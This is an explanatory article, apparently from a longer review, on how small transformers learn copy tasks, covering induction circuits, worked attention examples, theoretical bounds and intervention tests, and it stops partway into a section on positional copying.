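# Copy tasks in small transformers: induction circuits, their internal features, and transfer to other tasks

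## What is a copy task, and why train a small transformer on one?

A copy task is a prediction problem in which a model has to copy every token of the correct output from earlier in the input. After the letters `q f m a q f m`, for instance, a model that has learned the task gives nearly all its probability to `a`. Researchers use such tasks to study the transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. They train a very small one, usually with one to three layers, and then work out from its weights and internal activity how it copies. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behavior.

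The task is older than the transformer. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) traces it to 2014, when Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka gave a network a random list, repeated one item from it, and trained the network to output the item that had followed it in the list. The task's current use owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who found in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that two-layer transformers trained on text had developed this kind of copying mechanism and one-layer transformers had not.

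### How a transformer turns tokens into a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is a word or part of one in ordinary text, and often a letter or an arbitrary number in copy tasks. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens that actually come next receive more probability. The error is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct token, in units called nats. The loss is 0 nats when that probability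 is 1 and 0.69 nats when it is one half.

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It keeps one vector for each position in the sequence, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers use whatever earlier layers added, unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

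In a standard layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes each position by itself. Many studies of copying drop the MLP. Elhage and colleagues did so partly because they had made little headway in understanding MLPs, which they call a major weakness of their work. The omission matters less for pure copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes MLPs as neither necessary nor useful for its task and leaves them out.

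An attention layer consists of one or more heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at an earlier position gives a score for that pair. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. In symbols, with $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ and $d_h$ for the length of a key:

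$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that the weight $a_{ij}$ on that position is large. Softmax can make the weights very uneven. If one position scores 5 and nine others score 0, the first gets about 94% of the weight.

The four matrices enter the formula in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, and it determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, and it determines what the head writes once the weights are fixed. The split matters for copying because copying has the same two parts. A head needs a QK circuit that picks out the right earlier position, and an OV circuit that raises the probability of whatever token stands there. (The word "circuit" also has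 a wider sense: any set of components, with the connections between them, that together produce some behavior.)

The formula does not depend on word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the output of a head in the first layer, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Most transformers therefore use position encodings. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest kind, which adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding. More recent methods act inside the attention layers. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between the tokens, and ALiBi lowers attention scores as that distance grows. Some models have no explicit encoding (NoPE), and their only information about order comes from the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones. With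 position information, a head can learn to attend a fixed distance back whatever the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues found a few such heads even in one-layer models.

A head's weights and attention patterns suggest what it does. To test whether the model relies on a head for copying, researchers ablate it by setting its output to zero or to an average over other inputs, then run the model again. If the loss on the copied tokens rises, the copying relied on that head. An unchanged loss is weaker evidence than a rise, because a second head may be doing the same copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in a study of 34 transformers.

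### The main copy tasks

The simplest design is a block of $L$ random tokens written twice, such as `q f m a x q f m a x`. Each token the model must predict in the second copy appeared exactly $L$ positions earlier. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on sequences of this kind because, in ordinary text, a head can look like a copier when it merely favors earlier words that would plausibly fit next. Among random tokens, no word fits better than another. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses this test, measuring copying with a uniformly random sequence repeated once.

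A separator marks where the copy starts, as in `f q a m | f q a m`, where the bar stands for a special token. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) had the model copy strings of random letters after the separator. They drew each string's length at random, up to 300 letters in one experiment and up to 50 in another, and counted a copy as correct only if every letter was right.

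In a third design, the repeated segment sits inside random noise: `z p B K T R m c a B K T R j`. (The capitals are only for the reader.) Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, used sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, with a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appears twice. The segment's length and the gap between its two appearances vary between sequences. They drew the noise and segments from a skewed distribution, in which some tokens are much more common than others. A model that had learned only which tokens are common would fail their second test, which used uniformly random tokens and a segment of 25, longer than any in training.

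Bietti and colleagues repeat a pair of tokens instead of a long segment. For each sequence, they choose a few trigger tokens and assign each one an output token that always follows it. The rest of the sequence follows letter statistics from Shakespeare. In `t h e a k i s a k w a`, the trigger `a` goes with `k`, so the next token is `k`; in another sequence, `a` might go with `m`. The model can therefore store in its weights that `h` often follows `t`, but it has to get the partner of `a` from the current sequence.

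Two later papers simplify this design. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the answer is that item's label. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) places a single special token twice among random ones, the second time at the end. In `c w S g p b S`, the answer is `g`, the token after the first `S`.

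The shift-by-one task is even smaller. For the input `c a f b`, the target is `b c a f`. At each position the model must output the token one place to the left, except at the first position, where it must output the last token. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) train a single attention layer on this task in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They chose it because the first half of the induction circuit, the mechanism that larger copying models tend to develop, performs exactly this shift.

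Gonon and colleagues replace tokens with continuous vectors. The model receives $T$ random Gaussian vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ and then a query, which is a transformed, noisy version of one of them, $e = C e_{t_0} + \xi$. The position $t_0$ is random and hidden. The target is a linear map of the next vector, plus noise: $v = W_V e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$. For example, if the input is `e1 e2 e3 e4 e5` followed by a transformed, noisy `e3`, the target is a transformed, noisy `e4`. This is only loosely a copy task, since the output need not equal anything in the input, but it still involves finding a match and retrieving its neighbor. The loss is the mean squared error because there is no vocabulary to assign probabilities to.

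| Task | What repeats | Where the loss or score falls | What varies between sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random block | The whole block, once | Second copy (training often covers every position) | The tokens; sometimes the block length |
| String, separator, copy | The whole string | The string after the separator | The letters and the length |
| Segment planted in noise | One segment of 10 to 19 tokens | Second appearance of the segment | Tokens, segment length, both locations |
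| Pair fixed anew | A trigger and its output token | Outputs after the pair's first appearance, or the final token only | Which output goes with which trigger |
| Shift by one | Every token, one place later | Every position | The tokens |
| Continuous vectors | A noisy match to one vector | One prediction after the query | All vectors and the hidden position |

*Born a Transformer* (2025) adds two more distinctions, which are independent of those in the table. The string may or may not contain repeated tokens, and the copy may run forward or backward (`a b c | c b a`). The paper's theory predicts that models trained on short strings will copy longer ones more easily when every token is unique, and that direction will make no difference.

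The details of a copy task affect what a model learns, because some allow shortcuts. For example, if the block length never changes, a model can copy from a fixed distance back without comparing tokens.

### The loss on a repeated block

The random block also has a loss that anyone can work out in advance. Take a block of 25 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 64, and write it twice. Nothing predicts the tokens of the first copy, so no model can do better on average than to give each one a probability of 1/64. That costs $\ln 64 = 4.16$ nats per token. In the second copy a model that has learned to copy can put nearly all its probability on the right token, at a cost near 0. Over the 50 tokens the average is

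$$\frac{25 \times 4.16 + 25 \times 0}{50} = 2.08 \text{ nats.}$$

A model that ignores the repetition has a loss of 4.16 nats per token in both halves of the sequence. If the average loss falls from about 4.16 to about 2.08 during training, the model has learned to copy the first half. Some values in between can also be interpreted. Suppose a model has learned that the second half uses the same tokens as the first but has not learned their order. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 25 positions of the block, the right token gets at least 1/25. The loss is then at most $\ln 25 = 3.22$ nats per token on the second half and at most 3.69 on average. If a run stalls near 3.7, the model may have learned which tokens repeat but not their order.

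The figure of 2.08 assumes that the block length is constant. If the length varies, nothing marks the start of the second copy, so the loss on its first token is also the full 4.16 and the average cannot go below about 2.16.

The other concerns repeats inside the block. A block of 25 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 64 has 300 pairs of positions, each matching with probability 1/64, so the expected number of matching pairs is 4.7. Fewer than one block in 200 has no repeat. A model that looks only for the last occurrence of the current token will therefore sometimes find the wrong place. Matching on a longer run of tokens makes this less likely. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a random string of length $L$ over $D$ tokens contains the same run of $n$ tokens twice with probability below $L^2 / D^n$. For this block the bound is about 15% for runs of two tokens and 0.24% for runs of three.

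Copying is a form of in-context learning, which means using information in the input to predict better, with no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning in language models as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. In natural text, many things contribute to that difference, including topic, style and names. In the repeated block, the loss falls by more than 4 nats at a position the experimenter chose, and repetition is the only possible cause.

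### Why researchers use toy models

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model is copying from earlier in the passage or recalling its training data. Gonon and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Granny Susie and later breaks off after the word "Granny". A model might supply "Susie" because it found the earlier mention, or because its training data contained the phrase. Random tokens rule out the second explanation, because the example above has $64^{25}$, or about $10^{45}$, possible blocks, and no model could store a useful fraction of them.

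Training data is also unlimited. Song and colleagues generated new sequences at every training step, so no sequence had to be repeated. When they restricted the planted segments to a pool of fewer than about 740, their models did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, though the models could memorize the segments if the pool was small enough. An experimenter who reused a modest dataset could easily end up studying memorization by mistake.

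A small vocabulary also leaves much less to read. Elhage and colleagues multiply a head's OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table showing how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every token. They argue that this step leaves nothing mysterious about the algorithm of a one-layer model, but concede that there is still far too much for anyone to hold in their head, since a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a table with 2.5 billion entries. The table for a vocabulary of 64 has 4,096 entries and fits on a page. In a copying head, its diagonal stands out because attending to a token raises that token's own score.

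Small models also allow clean comparisons. Bietti and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on their trigger task. The one-layer model predicted about 55% of the repeated outputs correctly. The two-layer model got over 99% when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they changed. Song and colleagues saw a larger gap with planted segments, where a one-layer model learned only which tokens are common. The copying mechanism therefore probably needs both layers, which narrows down where to look for it.

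Copying is simple enough for proofs as well. A random string of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 carries 150 bits, and Jelassi and colleagues show that any model with a memory of fixed size fails more than half the time once the string holds clearly more bits than the memory. A transformer escapes the limit because it can look back at the whole input. Their experiments, with models of about 160 million parameters, pointed the same way: transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-memory competitor. (Models of that size are hardly toys, but the task is the same.)

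This approach gives up realism, since a two-layer attention-only network trained on random letters lacks most of what a large language model has. Elhage and colleagues said they were starting with the simplest models in the hope of finding patterns that also apply to larger ones.

### Three claims about copying

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from these experiments, and each needs its own evidence.

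One claim is that training on copying produces an induction circuit, in which a head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of its predecessor and a later head uses the marks to find what to copy. The evidence for this is good in ordinary transformers. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth of their models from 2 to 32 layers, along with the architecture and training settings, and report that every model that solved their task had strong heads of both types. But the link between copying and these heads isn't universal. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes transformers with an added component that copies directly. They copied repeated sequences better than standard models did, yet the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models. Any general statement about the link therefore has to specify the architecture, and probably the task too.

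A further claim is that researchers can read the circuit's contents, meaning that they can say what information the early head passes on and in what form the later head receives it. Barez and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for this. They define a "feature" as a structure in a network's activations that represents a concept, and they require that it both predict the concept's presence and affect the model's behavior when manipulated. They also warn that an explanation can identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same result. A copying model is a very favorable case because the experimenter knows beforehand what information the solution needs.

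The most ambitious claim is that the lessons carry over to other algorithmic tasks and to large language models trained on text. This is the main reason people outside the field might care about random letters, but it has the least direct support. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational for large models.

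## How does a transformer copy by matching?

To copy by matching, a transformer finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After `C A B D A`, it predicts `B`, because `B` followed the earlier `A`. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two-layer attention-only models do this. In the model they analyzed, one first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, called induction heads, used its output to locate the token to copy. Together, these heads form the induction circuit. The model was trained on ordinary text, but its induction heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times.

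### The circuit on five tokens

Suppose a transformer reads the sequence `C A B D A` and its vocabulary has only these four letters. Each letter is a one-hot vector of four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Suppose also that the residual stream at each position has eight numbers, in two slots of four. The first slot holds the token at that position, and the second starts out empty.

The previous-token head fills the second slot at every position by attending one place back and copying the letter there into the slot. The position of `B` then records both that its own token is B and that the previous token was A. No other position records the second fact.

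The induction head then computes a query from the first slot at the last position, which holds `A`, and computes its keys from the second slots. Using an earlier head's output to compute a later head's keys is called K-composition. The dot product of query and key is positive only where the second slot holds `A`, so `B` gets a positive attention score and everything else gets 0. Positions 2 and 5 also get 0 because their `A` is in the first slot, which the keys don't use.

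| Position | First slot | Second slot | Attention if a match scores 5 | Attention if a match scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | empty | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 2 | A | C | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 3 | B | A | 0.974 | 0.65 |
| 4 | D | B | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 5 | A | D | 0.007 | 0.09 |

The attention weights come from the softmax. With a match score of 5, `B` receives

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} = \frac{148.4}{152.4} = 0.974,$$

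where the 4 stands for the other four positions, each contributing $e^0 = 1$. With a match score of 2, the share falls to $7.39 / 11.39 = 0.65$.

The OV circuit does the copying. It reads the first slot at each position, averages the contents using the attention weights, and adds the result to the logits, which are the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. With a match score of 5, the average is 0.974 `B`, 0.013 `A` (from two positions), and 0.007 each of `C` and `D`. If the OV circuit multiplies this by 5, the logit of `B` is 4.87 and the others are below 0.1. If nothing else affects the logits, the model gives `B` a probability of 98%. With a match score of 2 and the same multiplier, the probability is 82%.

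A score of 5 is high enough in a toy example but too low in a long sequence. The models of Elhage and colleagues could process 2,048 tokens. If one match scored 5 and the other 2,047 tokens scored 0, the match would get only 7% of the attention. It would have to score about 11.2 to get 97.4% again.

The example has only one earlier `A`, but `C A B D A C A` has two. `B` and the second `C` each follow one of them, so each gets a score of 5 and about 49% of the attention. The circuit as described does not give more weight to the more recent one. When nothing matches, the weights still have to sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads then attended to a special token at the start of the text and contributed almost nothing.

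### The same steps in the weights

A trained network has no labeled slots, so researchers look for the same operations in products of its weight matrices. Let $t_j$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Write $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ for a head's QK and OV circuits. An ideal previous-token head adds one term to the embedding at position $j$:

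$$x_j = W_E\, t_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\, t_{j-1}.$$

The induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} x_j$, leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Both $x_i$ and $x_j$ have two parts, so multiplying out gives four terms. The one that matters for induction pairs the current token with the token before position $j$:

$$t_i^\top M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E.$$

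$M$ has one row and one column per vocabulary entry. Its entry in row `A` and column `A` is a position's score when the current token is `A` and the token before that position is also `A`. In the five-token example this score is 5, and $M$ is 5 times the identity matrix. In a trained model $M$ only needs large positive numbers on its diagonal and smaller ones elsewhere.

With $a_{ij}$ for the attention weights that the softmax produces from these scores, the head's main contribution to the logits at position $i$ is

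$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_U\, W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\, W_E\, t_j.$$

The product $W_U W_{OV}^{\text{ind}} W_E$ is the token-by-token table of the head's OV circuit. This table also needs a positive diagonal for copying. $M$ compares the current token with a candidate's predecessor, and the OV table raises the candidate's logit.

The other three terms of the attention score would interfere with matching if they were large. A model can keep them small by writing "previous token A" and "current token A" in different directions of the residual stream. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported this arrangement in a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. In the two-layer models he and his coworkers examined, the previous-token head copied token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK circuit mapped it back for comparison with ordinary token embeddings. The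 example's two slots therefore represent those models fairly well, although a real head can pass on only a limited amount of information.

Heads can combine in two other ways. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's queries. In V-composition, it enters the later head's values, so information moves twice. Elhage and colleagues removed all V-composition paths at once from their two-layer model while keeping the attention patterns fixed, and the loss barely changed.

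### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

A head in the first layer computes its keys from token embeddings, perhaps with position information. The key at `B` therefore encodes the token and possibly its position, but not that an `A` came before it. The head should attend to `B` in `C A B D A`, where the answer is `B`, but not in `A C B D A`, where the answer is `C`. However, the query at the final `A` and the key at `B` are the same in both sequences, so `B` gets the same attention score.

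This argument is about what a head can compute in the natural way. It does not show that a one-layer model must fail, since a big enough model could pack a record of every token and position into its weighted averages and leave the rest to the output step. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how big it would have to be. In their version of the task, the correct output at each position is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision gets this right on every sequence of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

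$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The result holds for any token embeddings, any position encoding and any function that turns the final vector into an output.

The proof uses the transformer to solve a communication problem. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, so her message must have at least $k$ bits to guarantee that he can name it. The proof interleaves their information in one sequence. Each of Alice's bits follows a symbol that Bob controls, which is `?` at his index and `0` elsewhere, and the sequence ends with another `?`. With Alice's bits `1 0 1` and Bob's index 2, the sequence is `0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`. The correct final output is the token after the earlier `?`, which is the bit Bob needs.

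In a one-layer model, Alice can compute her tokens' share of each head's weighted average without knowing Bob's symbols. For every head, she sends Bob that share and its total weight, with each number rounded to a number of bits proportional to $p$. The message takes $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor. Bob adds his own share, finishes the computation and reads off the answer. The message must then contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, which gives the bound. The argument fails with a second layer because the first layer can write Bob's symbol into the position of the bit after it, so Alice no longer knows what her tokens contribute to the second layer.

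A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision proportional to $\log n$, as long as the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. Increasing $n$ from a thousand tokens to a million doubles $\log n$ but multiplies the one-layer requirement by a thousand.

The theorem does less to explain actual training runs. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is about 147,000, well above what the bound requires at that length. The bound therefore does not rule out a one-layer solution, but their one-layer model formed no induction heads. The more relevant obstacle is probably that an ordinary first-layer head has no direct way to make its attention depend on the token before the one it attends to, as in the example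 of the two five-letter sequences.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the obstacle and leaving the depth alone. They changed each head so that its key at a position was a blend of the usual key there and the usual key one position back:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the head learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. They called these keys smeared keys. The first position keeps its ordinary key. One layer with smeared keys is enough for the five-token example. Suppose a head's query for `A` scores 5 against the ordinary key for `A` and 0 against the rest. If $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.1$, the position of `B` scores 4.5 because 90% of its key comes from the `A` before it. The two positions that hold an `A` score 0.5 each, so `B` gets 94% of the attention. If $\sigma(\alpha)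 = 0.5$, `B` ties with both `A` positions and gets about a third.

With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that small models had lacked access to the preceding token. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues say that induction heads may be only the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that other mechanisms may also contribute.

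### How little two layers need

The models that Elhage and colleagues examined had 12 heads per layer. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved that one per layer is enough and that the circuit needs no MLP. They wrote the target as a formula. For token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the prediction is

$$\mathrm{IH}(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} w_s\, x_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{\exp(x_L^\top W^\star x_{s-1})}{\sum_{r=2}^{L-1} \exp(x_L^\top W^\star x_{r-1})}.$$

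The matrix $W^\star$ measures the similarity of the current token $x_L$ to the token before each candidate $x_s$. The larger its entries, the more the weights concentrate on the best matches. If several candidates match equally well, the formula averages them, whereas in the task of Sanford and colleagues only the most recent one is correct. Both are called induction, but a model that solves one does not necessarily solve the other.

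In this construction, the first layer uses only position. An ALiBi encoding subtracts $p(z-1)$ from the score of a token $z$ places back, and the head cannot attend to the current token. The previous token then gets at least $1 - e^{-p}$ of the attention, or 99.3% when $p = 5$. The second layer uses only content, comparing $x_L$ with the stored predecessor of each candidate and copying the candidates that match. The residual stream needs twice as many dimensions as a token vector, as in the two-slot example. The worst-case error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-p}$ and does not depend on sequence length.

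A transformer that matches on only one token can still find the wrong place when letters repeat within a block. To compare several tokens at once, Wang and colleagues added heads to the first layer of their construction, roughly one for each distance back. Earlier work had suggested using either many heads or a third layer.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that neither is necessary. It considers Markov chains of order $k$, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. A model that does not know those probabilities can estimate them from the sequence by finding every earlier place where the last $k$ tokens occurred in the same order and counting which tokens came next. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can represent this estimate for every $k$.

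A slightly larger version with two heads in the first layer is easier to follow. Each of those heads compresses $k$ tokens into one vector by weighting them with powers of 3. Suppose $k = 2$ and the text ends in `D A`. The first head stores the current context as $(A + 3D)/4$, where the letters stand for their one-hot vectors. At every earlier position, the second head stores the two tokens before that position in the same way. If they were also `D A`, it stores $(3A + 9D)/12$, which is the same vector. If they were `A D`, it stores $(3D + 9A)/12$ instead, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors drops from 1 to 0.6. The second-layer head multiplies this cosine by a large constant to get its attention score, so positions whose context differs, even if only in order, receive almost no attention.

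This construction uses fewer heads, but it needs MLPs, layer normalization (which rescales each vector) and relative position encodings. Its precision must also grow with $k$, because the powers of 3 soon become very unequal. Like the other constructions, it shows only that suitable weights exist. *What One Cannot, Two Can* has a narrower result about learning. It proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds an induction head in a simplified two-layer model for chains of order 1.

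### Behavior and mechanism

The term "induction head" can refer to what a head does or to how it does it. Olsson and colleagues define it by behavior. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They chose this definition because reading a mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. The mechanistic definition requires a specific circuit, with keys that come from a previous-token head, a matrix $M$ that matches equal tokens, and an OV circuit that copies. Theorists sometimes use the term more loosely, as when *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) applies it to a whole transformer that computes the right function from input string to output string.

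A head can satisfy the behavioral definition without the circuit. A one-layer smeared-key model does so with no previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the five-token example, an early head at the final `A` would attend to the earlier `A` and copy its position, 2. A later head would then shift the position in its query by one and attend to position 3, where `B` stands. This mechanism uses Q-composition and works only if the residual stream contains position information. The later head's attention and output alone are not enough to distinguish it from the induction head in the standard circuit.

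Several measurements help distinguish these cases. To compute the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and repeat them four times after a start token. They then average the attention a head gives to the positions an induction head should attend to. A perfect induction head scores 1. A separate score measures how much a head attends to the previous token in ordinary text, which identifies candidates for the first half of the circuit.

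Copying has two measures. One runs the head on random tokens and compares how much it raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the others. The other needs only the weights. It takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ and computes

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

An eigenvector of this table is a mixture of tokens whose logits change in proportion to their weights in the mixture. The eigenvalue is the constant of proportionality. If all eigenvalues are positive, each mixture promotes itself and the score is 1. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so it scores near 0.

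Elhage and colleagues point out that the eigenvalue score can mislead. A two-token vocabulary is enough to show how:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This table has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect copying score. But attending to the first token (the first column) lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2. Such cases seem to be rare in practice, and the score agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables directly.

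An induction head must do both prefix matching and copying. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by the eigenvalue measure, but none could have been an induction head. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that had high prefix-matching scores but lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

The eigenvalues of $M$ provide a test of the matching half of the mechanism, since positive ones mean that the head attends more strongly when tokens are equal. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues both for $M$ and for copying. They considered whether this was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong K-composition could equally have come with negative eigenvalues, so the positive signs are still evidence. Olsson and colleagues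 later confirmed that the behavioral scores and the eigenvalue measures agree well in small attention-only models. For large models, the evidence comes mostly from behavioral scores alone.

### Testing the circuit by intervention

These scores all describe a head, but they don't show that the model depends on it. Ablation tests that dependence, though in a two-head circuit the result varies with the method. A full ablation sets a head's output to zero and lets everything after it change. Applied to the previous-token head, this removes the keys that the induction head needs. A pattern-preserving ablation also sets the output to zero but holds all later heads' attention patterns at their original values. The induction head then still attends to the right token, so the previous-token head can look unimportant even though those patterns depend on it.

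Combining the two approaches can show which route the information takes. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model with 99.99% accuracy on its task. When the researchers held the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings and removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, accuracy fell only to 99.98%. This shows that the first layer affected the output almost entirely through the second. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had also helped to predict the answer directly.

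Scherlis and his coworkers tested the attention patterns by replacing a head's pattern with an idealized one and measuring how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the start token and to exact one-token matches avoided about 65%. Allowing for two-token matches added another 10 points. In this test, the simple account described the previous-token head very well but left out a substantial part of the induction head's attention pattern.

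Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. The researcher states which information each part of the model needs, then replaces all other inputs to that part with values computed from an unrelated text. If the statement is right, the loss should not change. One study tested induction heads this way in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, at tokens in web text where induction tends to help. The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text, so a complete explanation has to recover the difference of 0.053.

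In the simple account, the induction head's queries come only from the current token's embedding, its keys only from the previous-token head acting on the token one place back, and its values only from the embedding of the token to be copied. The researchers tested these three claims one at a time and then together, and added to the account where it fell short.

| Information the account allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
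|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple circuit only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some irregular behavior of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Each percentage is the share of the 0.053 that a version recovered. The simple circuit recovered only 35% when all three claims had to hold at once, and the queries were its weakest part. Several first-layer heads change the current token's vector before the induction head reads it. Three of them attend largely to the current token and to other copies of it, and their output shifts the vector predictably, which the induction head's weights account for. The gain from the last three tokens is consistent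 with matching on more than one token. The remaining corrections are specific to English text. For example, the previous-token head often attends past an apostrophe to an earlier token, and at a period it attends more than usual to the period itself.

Elhage and colleagues had an early sign of this complexity. They measured composition by the size of the product of two heads' weight matrices, and their corrected diagram shows two of the induction heads using a head that attends to the last several tokens as well as the previous-token head. The original diagram showed the induction heads using only the previous-token head, partly because of a software bug.

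The 35% figure comes from one model trained on web text, and a model trained only on random letters would not need to skip apostrophes. Some of the gap probably carries over, because a copying model also gains from matching on more than one token, and its other first-layer heads could alter the vectors that the induction head reads. The simple circuit is therefore a good first hypothesis about a trained copying model, but high prefix-matching and copying scores do not show that the model's heads use only the information the simple account allows.

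## What other ways of copying do small transformers learn?

A transformer can copy a repeated block perfectly through positional copying, which uses only the distance between tokens and doesn't compare them. Suppose every training sequence is a random block of four letters, repeated over and over. Each letter after the first block is then the same as the one four places before it. To predict the next letter after `q f m a q f`, a head at the final `f` only has to attend three positions back, to the `m`. This distance is the same whatever the letters are. One layer is enough, because a first-layer head with position information can attend a fixed distance back.

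Such a head can even pass the usual test for induction heads. When a block of $K$ different tokens repeats, the token after the previous occurrence of the current one is $K-1$ positions back. A head that always attends $K-1$ positions back can therefore get a high prefix-matching score without using the tokens' identities. Training a language model does little to favor a head for the test's exact block length, but training a small model only on blocks of that length does favor one.

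### Copying from a fixed distance

One researcher trained small attention-only models on sequences of 24 letters, each a random six-letter block written four times. The models had one or two layers, four heads per layer and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. The researcher then used attention patterns and the eigenvalues of weight products to describe each model's algorithm in words.

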